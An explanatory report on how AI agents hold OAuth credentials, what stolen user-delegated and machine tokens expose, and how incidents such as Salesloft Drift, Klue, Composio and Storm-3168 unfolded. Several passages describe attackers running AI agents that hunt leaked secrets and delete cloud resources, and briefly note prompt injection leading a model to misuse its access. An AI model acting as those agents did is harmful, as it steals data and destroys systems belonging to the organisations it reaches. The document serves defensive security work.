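# Credentials for AI agents: what a stolen one exposes and how finely access can be revoked

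## What kinds of credential can an AI agent carry?

An AI agent is a program that works in a loop with a large language model. The model picks the next step, and the program carries it out by calling another system and returns the result to the model, until the task ends. Many of those systems hold data that only certain people may see, so the agent has to present a credential, which is a string or key that shows what the caller may do. If a credential leaks, the damage depends a good deal on whose rights it carried, and so does the owner's ability to shut it off without stopping people doing legitimate work.

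The usual vocabulary comes from OAuth, a framework that lets one program reach data at another with the approval of whoever controls the data. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, defines the version now in wide use. Its planned replacement, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), is still a draft. Before OAuth, a user who wanted one program to fetch data from another often gave the first program their password for the second. The first program could then do everything the user could, and the user could cut it off only by changing the password, which also cut off every other program that relied on it.

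### One request, from user to data

An invented company, used here as an example, has 400 salespeople and 200,000 customer records. The records are divided evenly among the salespeople, so each can read 500 that no other salesperson can. An assistant agent runs on 10 machines, each handling 40 salespeople's sessions.

Suppose one of them, Priya, asks the assistant which of her customers have contracts ending this month.

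1. The assistant sends Priya's browser to the company's *authorization server*, the system that issues tokens and can withdraw them. In OAuth's terms the assistant is the *client*, the program that requests and uses tokens. Its request names a *scope*, meaning the permissions it wants (here `records.read`), and the service where it wants to use them.
2. Priya signs in at the authorization server and approves. Her password never reaches the assistant. The server records her approval, and that recorded approval is the *grant* from which it will issue tokens.
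3. The browser returns to the assistant with a temporary authorization code. The assistant hands this code to the authorization server, along with proof of its own identity, and gets back an *access token*: a string it can present to the records service to show what it may do there. The server may add a *refresh token*, which lasts longer.
4. The assistant sends its query to the records service with the access token attached. The records service is the *resource server*, the one that holds the data and checks the token on each request.
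5. If the token passes, the records come back.
6. When the access token expires, the assistant sends the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token. Priya does not have to approve again.

OAuth documents also use "grant" for the procedure, so steps 1 to 3 make up the "authorization code grant".

The check in step 5 depends on the access token's format. Many authorization servers issue access tokens as JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are signed bundles of named fields. Under Bertocci's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, a resource server must verify that the signature matches a key from the authorization server, that the issuer is the expected one, that the token has not expired, and that its *audience* (the services it is valid for) includes the resource server itself. With other formats, the resource server instead checks with the authorization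 server that the token is still valid. This difference affects how quickly a revocation takes effect.

None of these checks limits Priya to her 500 records. The scope `records.read` covers a type of action and doesn't list customers. The limit comes from the records service, which has to read Priya's identifier in the token and apply her access rules on top of the scope. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, an IETF draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), requires resource servers to take the user's identifier into account when deciding on access. A service that checked only the scope would open all 200,000 records to every salesperson's token.

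### Three designs

By approving the agent above, Priya gave it a *user-delegated credential*, a token that gives access only to what both the scope and her own rights allow.

The agent can also act as itself, with no user involved. Under the client credentials grant, the assistant proves its identity to the authorization server with a secret or a private key, and receives an access token for rights that someone arranged in advance. Both the token and the secret or key are called *machine credentials*. Because any of the 400 salespeople might query it, the company's assistant would need rights to all 200,000 records, and its own code would have to limit Priya to her 500.

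In the third design, Priya signs in to the assistant, and her browser or app sends it a token that is valid only there. The assistant exchanges this token at the authorization server for a new one that is valid at the records service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) standardised this request. The first token is called the *subject token* because it identifies the person the agent acts for, and the new one is an *on-behalf-of credential*.

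Commercial agent platforms now offer all three. *Supported authentication patterns*, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) documentation for its agent identity service, lists them all. AWS added token exchange last, on 30 April 2026. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026), developers previously needed a separate consent flow for every protected service the agent called, and with the exchange users no longer have to go through each one.

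The differences appear in the fields of the access token the records service receives. The field names below come from Bertocci and from Jones and colleagues, but the values are invented.

| Field | Meaning | User approves the agent | Agent acts as itself | Service exchanges the user's token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sub` | the subject, whose rights apply | `priya` | `sales-assistant` | `priya` |
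| `client_id` | the registered program that requested the token | `sales-assistant` | `sales-assistant` | `sales-assistant` |
| `act` | the actor, who is acting for the subject | usually absent | absent | `sales-assistant`, if the server includes it |
| `aud` | the audience | `records-service` | `records-service` | `records-service` |
| `scope` | the permissions | `records.read` | `records.read` | `records.read` |

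Bertocci also requires an issuer (`iss`), an issue time (`iat`), an expiry time (`exp`) and a unique identifier for the token (`jti`).

Priya does not appear in the middle column, so the records service cannot apply her access rules. Its logs will show that the assistant read records but not who asked, unless the assistant passes that information along some other way.

The `act` field is optional, so an exchange can have two outcomes, which Jones and colleagues call *delegation* and *impersonation*. In delegation, the new token names both Priya and the assistant. In impersonation, it names only Priya, and the records service treats the assistant as if it were her. AWS describes its exchanged tokens as carrying both identities, but this is not yet the norm for agents. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) complains that agents often act indistinguishably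 from their users, so nobody can tell afterwards who did what.

McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that `client_id`, which appears in every column, does not fill the gap, because it identifies a registration at the authorization server and one registration can cover many agents. If the invented company's 10 machines share the registration `sales-assistant`, nothing in the table distinguishes a token on the third machine from one on the seventh, so an administrator who wants to cut off a single machine has no field to identify it by. The company would have to give each machine its own identity, such as a short-lived certificate for each running copy of the program. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) describe such certificates in *AI Identity* and note that they prove which process is calling but do not guarantee what it will do next.

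### Why a stolen token works

Most access tokens are *bearer tokens*. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines these as tokens that anyone who has one can use in the same ways as any other holder. The caller does not have to prove anything beyond having the token.

This follows from the checks in step 5, which test the token's signature, issuer, audience and expiry, all of which are the same in an exact copy. The signature stops a thief from editing the token, say to add a scope or push back the expiry date, but not from copying it. Encryption protects the token as it crosses the network, but not after it has arrived and a program has written it to a log file or a crash dump.

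Expiry limits the loss from a stolen token, and the operator of the authorization server decides when a token expires. The sample lifetimes in the standards vary widely. The access token in Jones and Hardt's sample response lasts an hour, the one in Jones and colleagues' sample exchange lasts a minute, and the timestamps in Bertocci's sample token work out at about 245 days. These samples aren't meant as advice, but they show how little the format constrains the choice.

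A stronger kind of token, called *sender-constrained*, works only if the caller also proves, with each use, that it holds a particular secret, such as a private key. Hardt and colleagues recommend that authorization and resource servers use one of the existing mechanisms for constraining tokens this way. Someone who copies such a token from a log can't use it without the secret. The protection is weaker against an attacker who has taken over the agent's machine, because the secret is there too. Even if hardware prevents the attacker from copying the secret, the attacker may still be able to make the machine use it.

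An attacker may not need to steal a credential if a malicious document can cause the language model to misuse access the agent already has. Kasselman and colleagues insist that the model must never see the credentials, so that an attacker at least cannot get it to reveal them.

### Credentials that obtain other credentials

An agent uses an access token to call a service. It uses refresh tokens, client secrets and private keys to get new access tokens from the authorization server, so losing one of these is usually worse than losing an access token.

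A refresh token outlives the access token, sometimes by a long way. Hardt and colleagues mention servers that extend a refresh token's life as long as the client uses it at least once every seven days. On such a server, a thief could keep a stolen token valid by using it weekly. A refresh token can also give broader access than the access token. An IETF draft describes a server that issues a minimal access token for the immediate operation, together with a refresh token that covers everything the user approved.

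A refresh token has two protections. It goes only to the authorization server, never to resource servers, so there are fewer places it can leak from. A client with its own credentials must also present them with the refresh token, so the token alone isn't enough. At the invented company, this second protection may be weak. If each machine stores the assistant's client secret next to its 40 refresh tokens, an attacker who breaks into one machine gets both.

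The client secret or private key matters most when the agent acts as itself, because whoever holds it can keep requesting new machine tokens until somebody replaces the secret or disables the client. Where the agent exchanges users' tokens, a thief with the secret can pose as the agent at the authorization server but still needs a user's token to exchange. The secret also helps prevent misuse of stolen tokens. Jones and colleagues warn that if a server does not require client authentication, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

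I say "usually" worse for a reason that has to do with breadth.

A static API key is a fixed string that a service issues once and accepts until further notice. Anyone who holds the key can use it to call the service directly, and it typically lasts a long time. Kasselman and colleagues call such keys an antipattern for agents, but the keys are still common. Otsuka and colleagues cite industry figures in which 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right.

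### Where agents strain the model

OAuth was designed for apps and servers. Someone clicks a button, the app makes a predictable set of calls, and the developer knows when writing the app which permissions it needs. Agents differ from this pattern in several ways.

An AI agent's tasks can last for hours. If Priya asks the assistant to go through all 500 of her customers overnight, an access token that lasts an hour will need to be renewed many times while she sleeps. Something on the machine has to be able to do that, so long tasks are a reason to keep the more dangerous kind of credential there.

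Agents also discover some of their access needs partway through a task. Halfway through the customer list, the assistant may need to check Priya's calendar, which she never approved. The company can request broad scopes at the start, most of which will go unused on most days, or let the agent interrupt her for approval. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to work out the permissions before the agent requests them, and they suggest a prompt on the user's phone for sensitive requests. They concede that the existing protocol for such prompts is poorly suited to confirmations needed mid-task. South worries that people who face thousands of requests will approve them by reflex.

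An agent may also call other agents. The assistant might hand the calendar work to a scheduling agent, which calls a third. Passing Priya's token along would give every agent in the chain a working copy. Exchanging the token at each step avoids that, and `act` fields can be nested to record the earlier actors. But Jones and colleagues specify that these earlier actors are informational only, and that a service must not base access decisions on them.

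The sources disagree about how serious these problems are. Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as one more running program and think existing standards, properly combined, cover most of what it needs. Otsuka and colleagues accept that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well, but consider the gaps beyond that structural and think more engineering alone will not close them. South argues that OAuth works well inside one organisation while the user waits for the answer, but may fall short once the work crosses organisations, runs unattended or serves several people at once. South's position seems the most useful of the three for a company like the invented one. By that test, OAuth works well for Priya's question about this month's contracts but may fall short for her overnight job, which runs unattended.

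## What does a stolen user-delegated credential expose?

Suppose the assistant writes Priya's access token to a log file and a stranger copies the token. The stranger can now query the records service as if they were the assistant acting on Priya's behalf, but only within the token's scope and Priya's own rights.

### The overlap of scope and rights

A user-delegated token gives access only to what both its scope (*S*) and the user's own permissions (*U*) allow, written *S* ∩ *U*. The examples below apply this to several tokens at the invented company, supposing it also has an administrator who can read every record and manage everyone's accounts.

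| Whose token | Scope | What a thief can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Priya | `records.read` | 500 records |
| Priya | everything | 500 records, plus her email, calendar and files |
| Administrator | `calendar.read` | one calendar |
| Administrator | `records.read` | 200,000 records |
| Administrator | everything | 200,000 records, the administrator's email, calendar and files, and the power to create accounts and change other people's access |

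A narrow scope limits the damage even when the user is an administrator, whose calendar token is less dangerous than Priya's token for records. If the scope is "everything", *U* lies inside *S*, so the overlap is just *U* and the damage depends entirely on who approved the access. An administrator's token is then much worse to lose than a clerk's, and it may also let the thief create a new account that keeps working after somebody revokes the token.

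*U* can also change after the approval. The records service looks up Priya's rights on each request, so if she starts managing ten colleagues and can see their customers, a token stolen earlier would give access to another 5,000 records.

The logs of real thefts fit this rule. Microsoft studied a series of data thefts from Salesforce, the online system where many companies keep customer records, and described the thieves' access as "inherited from user privileges". In one of those thefts, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026), many of the thief's queries succeeded, but some failed because the account behind the token lacked permission to read the table.

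### One token or all of them

A thief can use a stolen access token until it expires, which may be in an hour, but can copy a lot of data in that time. Salesforce returns up to 2,000 records per request, according to Datadog Security Labs, so a thief could copy Priya's 500 records in one request and the administrator's 200,000 in a hundred. A short lifetime does more to protect data created after the token expires, such as next week's email.

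A thief who steals a refresh token and also has the client's own credentials can keep getting new access tokens until the refresh token expires or somebody revokes it.

The third possibility is that the thief takes the whole token store. If the company keeps refresh tokens for all 400 salespeople in one database, the thief can reach all 200,000 records, 500 with each token. The records service still enforces each salesperson's limit correctly, but this no longer protects the records, because the thief can use every token in turn.

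A software vendor whose product connects to its customers' systems may keep tokens for hundreds of companies, and the biggest known thefts have been from vendors like this.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, sells an AI chat agent called Drift that customers can connect to Salesforce. From about 8 to 18 August 2025, an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export data from many of those customers' Salesforce systems (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google, 2025). The attacker counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in each system, then queried them. According to *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (The Hacker News, 2025), Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, though fewer may have lost data.

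Larsen and colleagues think the attacker mainly wanted more credentials. After exporting the data, the attacker searched it for AWS keys, passwords, and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Customers sometimes paste these into support cases, so permission to read the cases also exposes the credentials. The overlap therefore limits only the first step of a theft, because the stolen data may contain credentials for systems the original token could not reach.

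On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for the Drift app. This cut off all customers who used Drift with Salesforce, whether or not the attacker had touched their data. Workday, one of those customers, learned of the problem only on 23 August.

These tokens seem to have carried the rights of an *integration account*, which exists so that a program can log in and which no employee uses personally. Larsen and colleagues tell customers to search their logs for the "Drift connection user", which suggests that each company had connected Drift through a single account of this kind. Such a token is user-delegated in form, because somebody approved it and its subject is a user account. In practice it is close to a machine credential, because the account usually needs enough access to serve everyone who relies on the product.

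The same attacker also stole tokens for Google mailboxes that individual users had connected to a feature called Drift Email. On 9 August, the attacker used those tokens to read mail in what Larsen and colleagues call a very small number of accounts, but could not have reached any other mailbox at the same companies. The theft from one vendor therefore yielded some tokens that each opened a single mailbox and others that each opened a good part of a company's customer database. Google revoked the Drift Email tokens and switched off the connection between Drift and its own services.

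### Gainsight, November 2025

Gainsight's software, which helps companies keep their customers, also connects to Salesforce. Unit 42, the security research team at Palo Alto Networks, reports that Gainsight acknowledged on 3 September 2025 that it was a victim of the Drift theft.

On 19 November, Salesforce warned of unusual activity involving Gainsight's apps. According to Kudelski Security's *Compromise of Third-Party Application Gainsight Enables Salesforce OAuth Token Abuse* (2025), the attackers were making calls into customers' systems through the apps' "delegated privileges". That phrase suggests integration accounts more than individual employees' accounts, but it doesn't establish which were used. Salesforce revoked all the apps' access and refresh tokens. Microsoft lists accounts, contacts and service cases among the records attackers took in this series of campaigns.

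Estimates of the damage vary widely. Particle.news' *Salesforce Revokes Gainsight App Tokens After Suspected OAuth Abuse* gives Google's figure of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce systems. The attackers, ShinyHunters, claimed 285. Gainsight's chief executive said that only a handful of customers had data affected, according to Briefly's *Gainsight Expands Impacted Customer List Following Salesforce Security Alert*. Extortionists have reason to exaggerate and vendors to understate, but all three figures could also be roughly right, since a thief who holds 285 working tokens may not have used most of them.

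ShinyHunters also said they used secrets from the Drift theft to get into Gainsight. If that is true, stealing one vendor's stored tokens helped them reach another vendor's.

### Klue, June 2026

Klue sells research on its customers' competitors. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), on 11 June 2026 an attacker used a stolen token for GitHub, where Klue kept its source code, to add code to the service that handles connections to customers' systems. The added code collected access and refresh tokens. Huntress (2026), a security company that was also a Klue customer, traces the break-in to a credential that Klue had created for a prototype and then abandoned without switching it off.

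Salesforce alerted Klue on 12 June. Klue says it shut down the affected servers and replaced the OAuth credentials that same morning, while Datadog Security Labs says the credentials were revoked for all customers on 13 June. Either way, the attacker had about a day before the response began. That was long enough for what Huntress describes as a "bulk export of all accessible data" from its Salesforce system, including an almost empty file from a payments integration that it had installed and never used. The useful data was business contacts, price quotes and salespeople's notes. Huntress found no passwords or payment card data in the export.

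FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, reports in its *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) that more than a dozen organisations confirmed that the theft affected them. A second criminal group threatened to publish an unverified list of nearly 200 organisations. Salesforce (2026) announced on 17 June that no organisation could connect through Klue's app until further notice.

The published reports do not establish whether these tokens belonged to ordinary employees or to integration accounts. The failed queries in Datadog's logs show only that at least one account had limits.

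### Vercel, April 2026

The Vercel case is the clearest example of an ordinary employee's token. An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, had used a work account to sign up for a product from Context.ai, a small company whose AI agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Vercel itself was not a customer. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the employee clicked "Allow All", and Vercel's settings for Google Workspace, Google's office software, apparently allowed this. Context.ai has an interest in mentioning the settings, but administrators can usually restrict which apps employees may approve, and a restriction would have helped here.

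Attackers broke into Context.ai's servers and probably took the tokens of some of its users. Vercel (2026) describes what happened next:

1. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account.
2. That account gave access to the employee's account at Vercel.
3. From there the attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems.
4. The attacker read customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program loads when it starts and which often include API keys and database passwords.

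Vercel said the attacker reached a "limited subset" of customers and later added a small number of accounts to that group, but it did not publish a total. Customers could mark a variable as sensitive, and Vercel then stored it so that nobody could read it back. Arcade's *Vercel, Context.ai and the OAuth hoarding problem* reports no evidence that the attacker got any of those variables.

By the overlap rule, the token should have exposed one employee's mail and files. Vercel does not explain how the attacker got from there to the employee's other accounts, but Composio (2026), a company that attackers broke into the following month, describes one method. Some services let people sign in by clicking an emailed link, and attackers who held Composio employees' Gmail tokens used such links to get into other systems. A stolen token whose scope includes reading email can therefore also let an attacker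 into any service that signs its users in by email alone.

Context.ai had noticed the break-in in March and closed the affected servers. That could stop further thefts from them, but it couldn't cancel tokens the attacker had already copied, because Google accepts those whether or not Context.ai's servers are running. Context.ai did not learn until April, partly from Vercel, that the attacker had probably taken tokens. Vercel then published the app's identifier so that other companies could check whether their own employees had approved it. It also warned customers that even if they deleted their projects, the exposed keys would still work elsewhere until someone replaced them.

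### Why a new password may not help

People often change their passwords after hearing of a break-in, but this may do nothing against a stolen token. Priya used her password and a second login factor, such as a code from her phone, when she signed in and approved the assistant, but renewing access with the refresh token requires neither. The operator can set up an authorization server to cancel existing grants whenever a password changes. If the server doesn't do this, whoever holds the refresh token can keep using the old grant to get new access tokens.

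Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) likewise reports that the thieves in the Drift case never had to get past multi-factor login. They never had to sign in as a user either. Microsoft reports that the thefts through vendors set off none of the usual alarms for suspicious sign-ins and often looked just like the integration's normal traffic.

Multi-factor login can also fail without a stolen credential. In a campaign that began in mid-2025, callers posing as IT support talked employees into approving an attacker-controlled app disguised as a genuine Salesforce tool for moving data. The employees signed in themselves, so any second factor they entered was real. The attackers got a valid grant of their own, which an administrator has to find and revoke.

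Revoking the grant may not end all of a thief's access. Huntress advises Klue's customers to also consider ending all active sessions on the affected services, because a thief may have used a token to start a session that continues without the token.

### Token vaults

A *token vault* is a service that stores users' tokens and uses them on an agent's behalf. When Priya asks about tomorrow's meetings, the assistant sends the vault a request to read her calendar. The vault calls the calendar service with her token and returns only the result. The assistant's machine never holds the token, so the language model cannot reveal it and the machine cannot log it.

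Without a vault, an attacker who breaks into one of the company's 10 machines could steal the 40 refresh tokens stored there. With a vault, there are no tokens to copy, but the attacker can still send the vault requests for as long as the break-in lasts. The attacker can act for 40 people if the vault checks which users have sessions on which machine, or for all 400 if it accepts any request from the assistant. A malicious document that misleads the model can also cause unwanted requests to the vault.

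The drawback of a token vault is that it keeps all the tokens in one place. Composio, which runs one for AI agents, disclosed on 21 May 2026 that an attacker had got in. The attacker started with an internal AI tool that monitored for failures, moved on to the systems that repair them automatically, and then ran code in the environment where Composio carries out agents' requests. Encrypting the stored tokens gives little protection against an attacker who can run code there, because the vault has to decrypt a token to use it.

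Composio counted 5,001 leaked GitHub connections and about 40 to other services. Together these were about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies that it held about 1.7 million. The attacker probably also reached a cache containing 5,241 of the API keys that Composio's customers use to call the vault. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) reports that the theft also exposed the GitHub tokens of some Hyperagent customers, although Hyperagent's own systems were untouched.

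During the clean-up, centralising let Composio revoke tokens across roughly 100 types of connection from one place. It also deleted every customer API key created before a cut-off on 22 May, after warning that products still using an old key would stop working. But it could not revoke every credential. For most connections that used an API key, the end users had to replace the key at the service that issued it. Google refused to revoke some tokens for apps that a company's administrator had approved, even though it still accepted those tokens as valid. Composio also warned customers that deleting a connection from its dashboard doesn't necessarily cancel the token at the connected service.

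A vault's operator can reduce this risk by not holding the keys that decrypt the contents. 1Password (2026), which makes a password manager, disclosed in November that an attacker had used an employee's GitHub account to push malicious code to its backend services, much as happened at Klue. The attacker copied names, email addresses and other account information. 1Password says customers' stored passwords are safe because it does not have the keys to them. This is the company's own report, published six days after it began investigating, but the design supports it.

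An agent's vault can't fully copy this design, in which a person unlocks a password manager on their own device. Priya's overnight job needs a token at three in the morning, when her laptop is closed, so a server must be able to unlock it without her. Composio plans to let customers keep their own encryption keys, so that a copy of its database alone would not yield usable tokens. An attacker who can run code where the vault decrypts tokens, as this one did, might still collect them as agents use them.

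## What does a stolen machine credential expose?

A thief with a stolen machine credential is not limited to what any single user can access. At the invented company, the thief could read all 200,000 customer records, including those of salespeople who have never opened the assistant.

### The client credentials grant, step by step

Suppose the company drops user approval and lets the assistant act as itself.

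1. An administrator registers the assistant at the authorization server, creates a client secret for it and allows it to request `records.read`. In the records service, the administrator lets `sales-assistant` read every record.
2. Priya asks which of her contracts end this month. The assistant sends the authorization server its client ID, its secret and the scope it wants. Nothing in this request mentions Priya.
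3. The server checks the secret and returns an access token whose subject is `sales-assistant`. It normally leaves out a refresh token, since the assistant can simply present the secret again.
4. The assistant queries the records service and adds a filter of its own, `owner = priya`.
5. The records service checks the token, sees that `sales-assistant` may read everything, and returns whatever the query asks for.

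Only the filter in step 4 limits Priya to her own records, and a thief with the token can call the records service directly without that filter.

For a user-delegated token, the exposure was *S* ∩ *U*, the overlap of the scope and the user's rights. Here it is *S* ∩ *M*, where *M* is whatever the administrator assigned to the program. To serve everyone, the assistant needs an *M* that covers the rights of all its users combined:

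*M* ⊇ *U*₁ ∪ *U*₂ ∪ … ∪ *U*₄₀₀

Running the assistant on 10 machines doesn't reduce the exposure if they all use the same secret, because an attacker who breaks into any one of them can read everything. With user-delegated credentials, the same break-in would yield 40 refresh tokens and 20,000 records.

Losing the client secret is worse than losing an access token because the secret lasts longer and can be used to request any scope the administrator has allowed, while a token's scope is fixed. If somebody added `records.delete` for a clean-up job last year and forgot about it, a thief with the secret can get a token that deletes records, while a thief with only a `records.read` token can't delete anything.

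### One permission name, two meanings

Programs use Microsoft Graph to reach mail, files and calendars in Microsoft 365, an online office suite. Graph offers both kinds of access, which Microsoft calls *delegated permissions* and *application permissions*. The permission to read mail has the same name in both.

| | `Mail.Read` as a delegated permission | `Mail.Read` as an application permission |
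|---|---|---|
| Whose mail it opens | the signed-in user's | everyone's in the organisation, by default |
| Who can approve it | the user, if the organisation allows that, or an administrator | an administrator |
| Does a user have to sign in? | yes | no |
| Field in the access token | `scp` | `roles` |

If Priya's assistant has the delegated version, a thief with her token can read Priya's mail. With the application version, the thief can read the mail of all 400 salespeople, the chief executive and the legal department. The administrator who approves the request may not notice that "application" means this much broader access.

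In late November 2023, Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, guessed the password of an old Microsoft test account that had no second login factor. The account was in a test *tenant*. A tenant is an organisation's own area of Microsoft's cloud, with its own users and settings. From there the group took over an old test application that still had high-level access to Microsoft's corporate tenant. The group created more applications and used the old one to give them `full_access_as_app`, an Exchange permission that opens every mailbox.

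Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024. It said the group had read a "very small percentage" of corporate email accounts, including those of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. The attackers chose which mailboxes to read and could have read far more. An old permission that no one had removed gave them this access, so they didn't need anyone in the corporate tenant to make a new mistake.

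### A service account that can act as anyone

With *domain-wide delegation* in Google Workspace, a program's own account (a *service account*, in Google's terms) can obtain tokens in the name of any user in the organisation without asking that user. This combines features of user-delegated and machine credentials.

1. An administrator enters the service account's ID in the Workspace settings, with a list of scopes.
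2. When the program needs Priya's calendar, it writes a short request naming itself, Priya and the scope, and signs it with the service account's private key.
3. Google checks the signature and the list of scopes, then returns an access token for Priya that lasts up to an hour.

Each of these tokens follows the overlap rule, so a token for Priya gives access only to what Priya can access. But whoever has the private key chooses the name in step 2, so a thief can get tokens for all 400 salespeople and the administrator. The key, which fits in a small text file, is therefore about as dangerous as a stolen database of everyone's refresh tokens.

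The administrator's entry lists scopes but not users, so the scopes are the main limit on what a thief can do. If the list contains only permission to read calendars, the thief can read every calendar but no mail. If it includes permission to manage user accounts, the thief can act as an administrator and create new accounts.

An attacker may be able to create a new key instead of stealing the existing one. Hunters, a company that sells threat-detection software, pointed out in 2023 that Google attaches the delegation to the service account and not to a particular key. Anyone allowed to create keys for that account can therefore make one and use it to act as any Workspace user. At many companies, the people with that permission probably include developers who nobody realizes could read the chief executive's email.

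### Storm-3168, June 2026

Machine credentials can also let the holder change or delete things, and an intrusion in early June 2026 shows how quickly an attacker can use that access. The attacker used two stolen *service principals*, the identities that applications have inside a tenant, to target an organisation's systems on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Weizman and Mudi (2026), in *Storm-3168*, describe the attack as agent-driven. Microsoft calls the activity Storm-3168, and others call the attacker JADEPUFFER. Sysdig, a cloud security company, had earlier described a JADEPUFFER attack as the first ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish.

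The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026) gives the sequence, which took about 18 hours in all:

- The attacker used one service principal to look around. Over almost 16 hours, it made more than 300 read operations, listing virtual machines, subscriptions (Azure's billing and management units) and the resources in them.
- About 90 minutes later, the second service principal began some exploring of its own. It listed machines and resource groups across two subscriptions within five seconds.
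- After 16 hours, the attacker used the second service principal to list the configuration stores of web applications, probably in search of more credentials.
- Soon afterwards, the same service principal made more than 150 destructive or credential-collecting operations in 35 minutes. The destructive part took about seven minutes and included over 100 attempts to delete storage accounts.

The attacker deleted most of the targeted storage accounts. Every attempt to delete an Azure SQL database failed because the attacker mistakenly specified an API version that Azure does not support for those databases. A corrected request might have worked, so the surviving databases are not good evidence that access control succeeded.

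The attacker also targeted a key vault, where Azure customers store secrets and encryption keys, and the locks that protect resources from deletion. These locks help prevent accidental deletion, but they do little against a thief whose credential can remove them. Weizman and Mudi also list virtual machines and web applications among the targets.

For most of the 18 hours the attacker only read, averaging about one request every three minutes. The deletions then came roughly every four seconds. An administrator who noticed the reading would have had hours to revoke access, but a few minutes at most if they waited for the first deletion.

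### Attackers who search for secrets with AI agents

In two other campaigns, attackers used ARTEX, a framework for running AI agents that find and exploit weaknesses. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), published on 21 October, describes one of these campaigns, by Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft had linked to China in 2024. The group used ARTEX to speed up a supply-chain attack involving ConnectWise, whose software IT providers use to manage their clients' computers. It was then able to abuse application credentials across Microsoft 365 environments.

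Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), published on 5 November, reports that in the other campaign, attackers had ARTEX agents search GitHub for OAuth client secrets that developers had left in their code. This did not require breaking into a supplier. With a working secret, an agent could request tokens as the application and act inside its tenant. Agents used this access in several ways at the organisations they had got into. The client credentials grant requires only the secret, so the attackers did not have to deceive an employee or get past a login prompt.

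One secret can also give access to more than one organisation. A software vendor often registers its application once, and each customer then gives that application permissions in its own tenant, so the vendor's secret works in all of those tenants. Jones (2026) reports in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* that the agents used stolen credentials against customer tenants of this kind. The same concentration of access made the thefts from Salesloft and Klue so large, but here the attacker might need only one secret.

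### How many secrets leak, and how much they open

Most published figures on this come from companies that sell a remedy, so they need some care.

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, reported in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* that 70% of the valid secrets it had found in public GitHub repositories in 2022 still worked. This is the most useful of these figures, because GitGuardian can test whether a key still works, and a key that has been public for over two years should have been revoked. The figure doesn't show what the keys open, though, and some may belong to abandoned hobby projects. A GitGuardian employee also wrote *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), a sponsored article in Help Net Security. The headline is plausible after the ARTEX campaign, but the article also advertises GitGuardian's product for replacing secrets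 automatically.

Secrets leak inside organisations as well. People paste passwords and keys into the free-text fields of the company directory, where many colleagues and programs can read them. Microsoft found more than 40,000 exposed credentials in the directories of 2,500 tenants, though some may have expired and would not have let an attacker in. It announced the finding along with a new alert in Defender, its security product, and claimed that AI tools have cut the time attackers need to exploit such credentials from hours to seconds.

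Entro Security, which sells software for managing machine identities, reported in its *2025 State of Non-Human Identities and Secrets in Cybersecurity* that 97% of machine identities had more privileges than they needed. This figure is a poor measure of the size of the problem, because it counts an application with one unnecessary read permission the same as the test application in the Midnight Blizzard attack. It is still plausible that excess privileges are common, because developers notice when a program stops working for lack of permissions but get no comparable signal when it has too many.

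### Giving the program fewer rights

The most direct way to reduce the damage is to make *M* smaller. Most cloud platforms let an administrator limit a program to particular resources as well as to particular actions. On Azure, a service principal can have rights over a whole subscription, one group of resources or a single storage account. Exchange Online, the mail service in Microsoft 365, lets an administrator restrict an application to a chosen group of mailboxes. But Exchange adds this restricted permission to whatever the application already has, so an application with organisation-wide `Mail.Read` can still read everyone's mail until the administrator removes that permission.

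Separating read permissions from write permissions is even easier. The assistant only answers questions, so it doesn't need permission to delete a record or remove a lock.

At the invented company, however, the assistant needs access to every record as long as it serves everyone. If the company always sends the same 40 salespeople to the same machine, it can give each machine its own identity with rights to just those 40 people's customers. An attacker who breaks into one machine then gets credentials for 20,000 records. But when a machine fails, the other nine can't take over its users until somebody gives them rights to those users' customers.

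Giving each machine its own identity doesn't by itself limit what a thief can read. If all 10 machines can read all 200,000 records, stealing one machine's credential exposes as much as stealing the shared secret. The company would still have clearer logs and could cut off one machine without stopping the rest.

A credential shared at a higher level can also undo the separation. Entra, Microsoft's identity system, lets a developer define a *blueprint* from which organisations can create any number of agents, each with its own identity. Datadog demonstrated that an attacker who adds a credential to the blueprint can sign in as every agent made from it, in any tenant. An administrator who looked only at the list of agents could easily miss that one credential gives access to all of them.

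### Getting rid of the stored secret

The ARTEX agents found client secrets on GitHub, where developers had pasted them. A program doesn't need a secret that could leak this way if the platform it runs on confirms its identity. This is generally called *workload identity*, where a workload is any running program or service.

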